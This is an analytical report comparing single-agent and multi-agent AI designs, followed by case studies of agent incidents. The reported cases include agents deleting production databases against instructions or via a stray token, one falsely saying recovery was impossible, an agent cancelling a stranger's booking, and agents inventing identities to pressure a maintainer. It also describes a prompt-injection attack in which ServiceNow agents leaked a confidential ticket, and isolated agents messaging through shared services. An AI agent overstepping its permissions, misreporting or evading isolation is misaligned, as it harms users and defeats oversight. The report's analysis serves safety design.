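The best-known company report in favour of several agents is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025. The system answers research questions by having a lead agent send sub-agents to search in parallel. Anthropic reports that, with Claude Opus 4 leading and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 searching, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. This gain is relative, so it could mean an improvement from 20% to 38%, or from 45% to 86%.

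Anthropic found that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), a summary of the post, reports that token use explained about 80% of the variation in performance in one analysis. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore have come from using more tokens. Tran and Kiela found that teams mostly lost their advantage when both designs had the same budget, but the agents they tested had no tools. Anthropic's sub-agents could bring back pages that the single agent had never opened, which is a reason to expect more from a team.

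Anthropic regarded most coding as a poor fit for this design because the parts depend on each other too much. The company has since run larger experiments in coding as well. Slides from the University of Texas at Austin describe one in which 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The work took two weeks, about 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system. Its machine code was less efficient than what GCC, a standard compiler, produces with optimisation switched off. One unsolved problem can also hold up all 16 agents, according to the slides. The experiment doesn't show what one agent could have done with the same money.

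By October 2026 Anthropic was advising many business customers to merge their agents. Anthropic reports in *Building agents* (2026) that a single agent often gave better answers than a team of sub-agents, and often cost less and ran faster. The single agent sees short descriptions of its instructions and tools and loads the full versions only when it needs them. Of two customers Anthropic does not name, one had struggled to make about a dozen specialist agents sound consistent, and the other found a single agent roughly twice as fast as its team.

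The problems it describes are much like Microsoft's. Companies give each department its own sub-agent, so the system copies the organisation chart. Handoffs lose details, teams build overlapping agents that nobody owns, and each team tests only its own part. AWS recommends almost the opposite, telling customers to give every agent one atomic function. Microsoft's on-demand files later became a feature called skills, which Mehta says Anthropic inspired, so the two companies' current designs are not entirely independent.

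Anthropic still recommends sub-agents when a crowded context measurably harms performance, when tasks can run in parallel, or when one agent keeps choosing the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions. Its earlier guide for programmers, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), suggests giving them side tasks, such as finding out how an existing service handles logins, so the details don't fill up the main session.

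Merging agents can also remove a useful check. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), in the German trade publication KIberblick, retells an example from the October post. A customer-support system became faster after its specialist agents were merged into one, but the merged agent then answered a question about a delivery date without looking the date up. The shipping specialist would have looked it up as part of answering. A harness could enforce the same step on a single agent, but somebody would have to notice that it was missing.

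### Cognition's change of position

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, took the opposite position in a June 2025 essay, *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) summarises the essay's two principles: agents should share their full history, not just messages, and every action contains unstated decisions that may conflict with another agent's. *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* (Floyd) discusses an example in which two agents build parts of the game Flappy Bird without seeing each other's work, and the parts don't match even when both agents are given the full task.

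Walden Yan, Cognition's chief product officer, also doubted that models were good enough at working together. In an interview, *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), Yan said that people working together keep track of what their colleagues know and need to hear. Yan did not think models could do this reliably yet.

Ten months after the essay, Cognition announced that conditions had changed and that Devin now used several agents for some purposes. The company kept much of its original objection. In its new designs, several agents contribute ideas but only one writes the code, according to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026). A separate agent reviews the result, and a small, fast model can call a larger one for help with difficult parts. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58% of them severe. We can't tell how much of this is due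 to the separate reviewer without knowing how many bugs the writing agent would have found by reviewing its own work.

Cognition uses one writer for consistency, but the rule could also help with containment. Agents that only read and comment don't need permission to change anything, so a harness could remove that permission without making them less useful. LangChain sells tools for building agents, and its response to the 2025 essays, *how and when to build multi agent systems*, similarly argued that reading is easier to divide among agents than writing. The invoice desk already follows this pattern, since only the paying agent changes anything outside the firm's own forms.

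Cognition also now uses more than one writer. In *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins*, a coordinating agent divides a large job among several others, each on its own virtual machine, and resolves any conflicts in their results. Separate machines stop one agent from accidentally overwriting another's files. But each worker is a complete Devin, with its own command line and browser, so the system divides the work among general agents rather than narrow ones.

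Devin's share of the code changes in Cognition's own projects rose from 16% to 80%, according to the technology publication Latent Space's introduction to an interview with Yan. The rise can't be credited to the new architecture, because models improved over the same period and Cognition has an obvious reason to use its own product. In November 2026 Cognition launched Devin Bots, which can oversee a software project for days or weeks (Shao, 2026, *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*).

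### Why some specialists remain

Security is a minor part of these companies' reasons for keeping several agents. Anthropic mentions separate permissions as a strength of sub-agents, but needing them isn't one of the three circumstances in which it recommends sub-agents. Cognition mainly wants better code and faster work.

Microsoft comes closest to keeping specialised agents as a safeguard. AbdulAziz describes a general agent that adapts to new situations alongside specialised agents for well-understood kinds of incident. The specialised agents follow proven procedures that include safeguards, so the same problem is handled the same way each time. Microsoft also lets customers build sub-agents for areas such as networking, databases and storage. These are arguments for predictable behaviour, which an auditor might well value, but a shared identity doesn't force a sub-agent to follow its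 procedure.

Teams of agents also appeal to people for reasons unrelated to errors or damage. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) is a developer's enthusiastic account of Grimm, an internal tool at the investment firm Situational Awareness that runs from two to more than 100 copies of Claude on one development machine. The developer had spent too much time waiting for a single agent to finish. Grimm's agents can communicate with each other, and the developer no longer writes code or uses a command line. The developer consults for the firm and discloses that the firm has a large stake in Anthropic. Running many agents on one machine may save a lot of time, but it separates them less than Cognition's design does.

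### Better models and commercial interests

Anthropic and Cognition both attribute their changes to better models, but Anthropic now recommends fewer agents and Cognition recommends more. Anthropic tells customers that models often no longer need separate routers, planners and specialists. Cognition thinks collaboration between agents has become practical. These positions are compatible if better models reduce the need for subject specialists and make it easier to coordinate reviewers and parallel workers. Given the scaling study's 45% threshold, we would also expect stronger models to gain less from a team. But a company that changes its model and its architecture at the same time can't tell which change helped.

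Anthropic sells tokens, so its advice to use fewer of them deserves some credit, especially since its 2025 post promoted a design that used far more. KIberblick nevertheless calls the October post partly an advertisement, because it promotes Anthropic's own migration tools. The advice also has support from outside the company. KIberblick reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, found in early October that teams of agents gave hardly better results at a much higher cost.

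Companies also have little reason to write about projects that failed. Microsoft's posts are valuable because they describe real failures, but they present those failures as steps towards a product Microsoft now sells. *Building an internal agent* reports that sub-agents often seemed necessary, but that each time there was an alternative that felt more natural. Companies seldom publish success stories about decisions like that, so published accounts probably exaggerate how often companies need several agents.

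Following Anthropic's own instructions for merging agents would produce much better evidence. As KIberblick summarises them, a company should collect about ten tasks with known good answers, then merge one sub-agent at a time and compare individual results after every step. It should also run each task more than once, because in one example a new fault appeared in only one of two runs. Ten tasks are enough to start with, but they can't rule out rare errors. If a merger caused a new failure in one case out of ten, a single run of ten independent tasks would miss it 35% of the time.

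A company could use these tests to check whether the merged agent gives worse answers. The tests wouldn't show that it had inherited every specialist's permissions, because an agent can answer all ten questions correctly without using most of its permissions. To compare containment, the company would also have to list what each design can access and test whether each can carry out prohibited actions.

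## Incidents and how far the damage spread

When an agent damages a live system, we learn some of what it could reach, even if nobody had listed its permissions beforehand. For each incident, we can ask what authority the agent held, what it reached, and whether separate agents would have changed the outcome or whether narrower permissions would have been enough. Answering the last question requires judgement, because nobody has rerun these incidents with a different design.

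### A live database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform on which an AI agent builds and runs software. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did this during a freeze on changes to live systems, despite instructions not to proceed without a person's approval.

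The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible confession whatever went wrong, and this agent had just been mistaken about the recovery.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this should never be possible, according to SFist (2025). The company introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, improved its recovery tools and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. None of these changes requires a second agent. Splitting the job between a coding agent and a database agent would have helped only if the coding agent had no access to production data, and Replit could remove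 that access from a single agent too.

### A token created for website addresses

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that supplies software to car-rental businesses. The agent's task concerned only the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

The agent searched for an API token, a kind of password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote in a post quoted by The Daily WTF that the company had created the token to manage website addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent deleted the production database in nine seconds, disrupting the business for more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database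 in 9 Seconds*.

Abdelwahab gives the view of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token covered PocketOS's entire account. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, but Abdelwahab concedes that its website didn't make the choice clear.

A project token might not have prevented the deletion, though. Abdelwahab says these tokens limit where a program can act, but mentions no limit on what it can do there. If PocketOS needed to manage addresses for its live service, a token for that project could perhaps have deleted the live database too. A token that allowed only address changes would have been much safer.

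Railway recovered the data. Its website delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the API that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, which limits the damage whether the request comes from a general agent, a narrow agent or a person.

This agent's instructions already limited it to a narrow task. Giving the live system to a second agent would not have helped if the first agent could still read the file containing the token. Microsoft's practice of keeping real credentials off the machine that runs the agent's code would have addressed the problem directly.

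Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through tools that Railway defined in advance, and writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can also do harm through access its user meant it to have.

### A stranger removed from a gym waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on Claude, to book gym classes. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third.

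According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the booking system checked whether customers were allowed to make a booking or join a list, but not whether a place they cancelled was their own. Andrew told the agent to undo the deletion, but it couldn't, because the system correctly blocked it from adding another customer to the list.

Accounts differ on how far Andrew prompted this. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that asking to move up a waiting list, when the gym offered no legitimate way to do so, invited the agent to find a way around the rules. The Next Web counters that the agent had cancelled the stranger's place before Andrew asked. Information Age reports that some members of the public doubt the whole story, partly because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. The software company declined to discuss it.

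If the story is accurate, the agent needed only an ordinary customer's access. A separate booking agent would have needed the same access and could have removed the same person. Andrew's harness could have blocked cancellations, but Andrew would then have had to cancel unwanted classes by hand. The software company could have protected every customer by adding the missing check.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded by repeating the May guidance's advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks and without broad access. It also recommended that a person approve the agents' actions. Most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk, so limiting agents to low-risk tasks would have helped little here. Approval might have helped if the request showed whose place the agent was about to cancel.

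### A ticket agent that recruited a stronger one

Now Assist, from the business software company ServiceNow, lets customers run several agents that can call on one another. The security firm AppOmni showed that someone with few privileges could exploit this. Its researcher Aaron Costello set up one agent that sorted support tickets and another that could read and change records. Costello also created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's, and planted instructions in one of that user's tickets.

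In one of AppOmni's tests of ServiceNow agents, an administrator had an agent handle the attacker's ticket. That agent recruited a second, which copied confidential text from another ticket into the attacker's. In other tests, agents gave the attacker an administrator's role or emailed data out. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. AppOmni describes no attacks on customers.

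Both agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the work, not those of the user who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's default settings also grouped agents on the same channel into one team, where they could find and use each other.

According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks. The company had, however, supplied patches in October 2025 for another flaw from AppOmni's research, CyberScoop reported. Customers can change the settings, but many may not know that their agents share a team.

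The product had divided the work and the tools among its agents, but not the authority. A single general agent with the administrator's privileges could have copied the same text, so the division gave no protection. It may have given false reassurance, because anyone who inspected the first agent's tools would have thought that agent harmless.

AppOmni recommends putting harmless and powerful agents in separate teams and requiring a person to approve sensitive actions. The firm sells a product that monitors agents, but customers can follow this advice without it. ServiceNow could also let an agent working on a ticket read only what the ticket's author may read. That limit would have protected the confidential text whether the system used one agent or two.

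### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

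AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and the agents used it for things nobody had authorised. They did not break out of their test environment. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure rather than a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it.

AISI is now adding finer network controls. Allowing access only to approved download sites would probably have stopped most of these actions, but any approved site that also accepts posts would still have been a way to reach people.

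### The incidents compared

| Incident | Authority held | What the agent reached | Would separate agents have helped? | Would narrower permissions have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, 2025 | Write access to live data during development work | Business records, later recovered | Only if the coding agent had lost access to live data | Yes |
| PocketOS, 2026 | A stray token for the whole hosting account | The live database, later recovered | Only if the first agent could not read the token | Yes, if the token had allowed only address changes |
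| Gym booking, 2026 | An ordinary customer's access | A stranger's place, not restored | No | Yes, if the harness or the gym had blocked the cancellation |
| Now Assist, 2025 | An administrator's privileges, available to both agents | A confidential ticket, in a test | No, the agents were already separate | Yes |
| AISI test, 2026 | Open internet access | Real people and a software project, with no known harm | No, each run already had its own agent | Probably |

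Narrower permissions would probably have helped in all five cases, but dividing the work would not have been enough in any of them. Most of these agents had permissions their task didn't require. An agent working on a test copy doesn't need access to live data, and one sorting tickets doesn't need to read confidential ones. An organisation can simply remove such permissions.

Separate agents can help most when one job needs two permissions that are dangerous together, as on the invoice desk, but these incidents don't show how well separation works for that kind of job.

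### Hidden connections through shared services

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident, which also affected the AI platform Hugging Face, in which agents meant to work in isolation began communicating through a shared service. Two agents that can both read from and write to the same place can exchange messages, whatever handoffs the design specifies, so separating agents also means separating the services they use.

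Something similar happened on a smaller scale in AISI's test. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and reused them. Each agent was working on the exercise separately, rather than doing one part of a shared job. A firm that runs many copies of one general agent in parallel faces the same problem.

The number of hidden connections grows quickly with the number of agents. If 50 agents can all read and write in one folder, each can reach the other 49, which makes 2,450 possible routes from one agent to another. Parisel's map of which agents can influence each other would need an arrow for each route, but a diagram of the official handoffs might show none of them.

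Suppose the invoice desk keeps attachments in a folder that all three agents can open. The reading agent could then save text from an email where the paying agent would find it, and the form would no longer be the only link between them. The firm could close this route by preventing the reading agent from writing to the folder or the paying agent from reading it. It would need to check agent memories, logs and software stores in the same way. Agents with internet access can also use any public site that accepts posts as a shared folder.

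### Missing rates, successes and failures

News reports of incidents don't include the number of similar agents that ran without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. AISI's test does give a rate. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs overall, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. But AISI had disabled some of the models' safeguards, and in several runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means. The rate for an agent doing office work could be very different.

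Incidents are also a poor basis for comparing designs. If nine out of ten firms used a single agent with broad permissions, we would expect about nine out of ten incidents to involve one, even if teams of narrow agents were just as dangerous.

Successful containment usually goes unreported. If PocketOS's token had allowed only address changes, Railway would have refused the deletion, and probably nobody outside the two companies would have heard about the attempt. Firms could provide better evidence by publishing how often their harnesses refuse an action and how many of those refusals prevented harm. Experiments can count such refusals, as the CapScope study did.

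Other failures remain unknown because nobody notices or discloses them. Anthropic revealed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and one of these incidents went undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). In the gym case, nobody seems to have told the person who lost their place.

Several AI developers disclosed incidents within about three weeks that summer. This may reflect a greater willingness to look for and publish problems as much as a rise in the number of incidents. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the disclosures were responsible but also served as marketing for the models' capabilities.

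Some kinds of damage are also easier to notice than others. A company soon discovers that its database is gone, but a false account number that passes through three agents results in a payment that looks normal. Published incidents therefore probably overrepresent sudden destruction and underrepresent errors passed from one agent to another.
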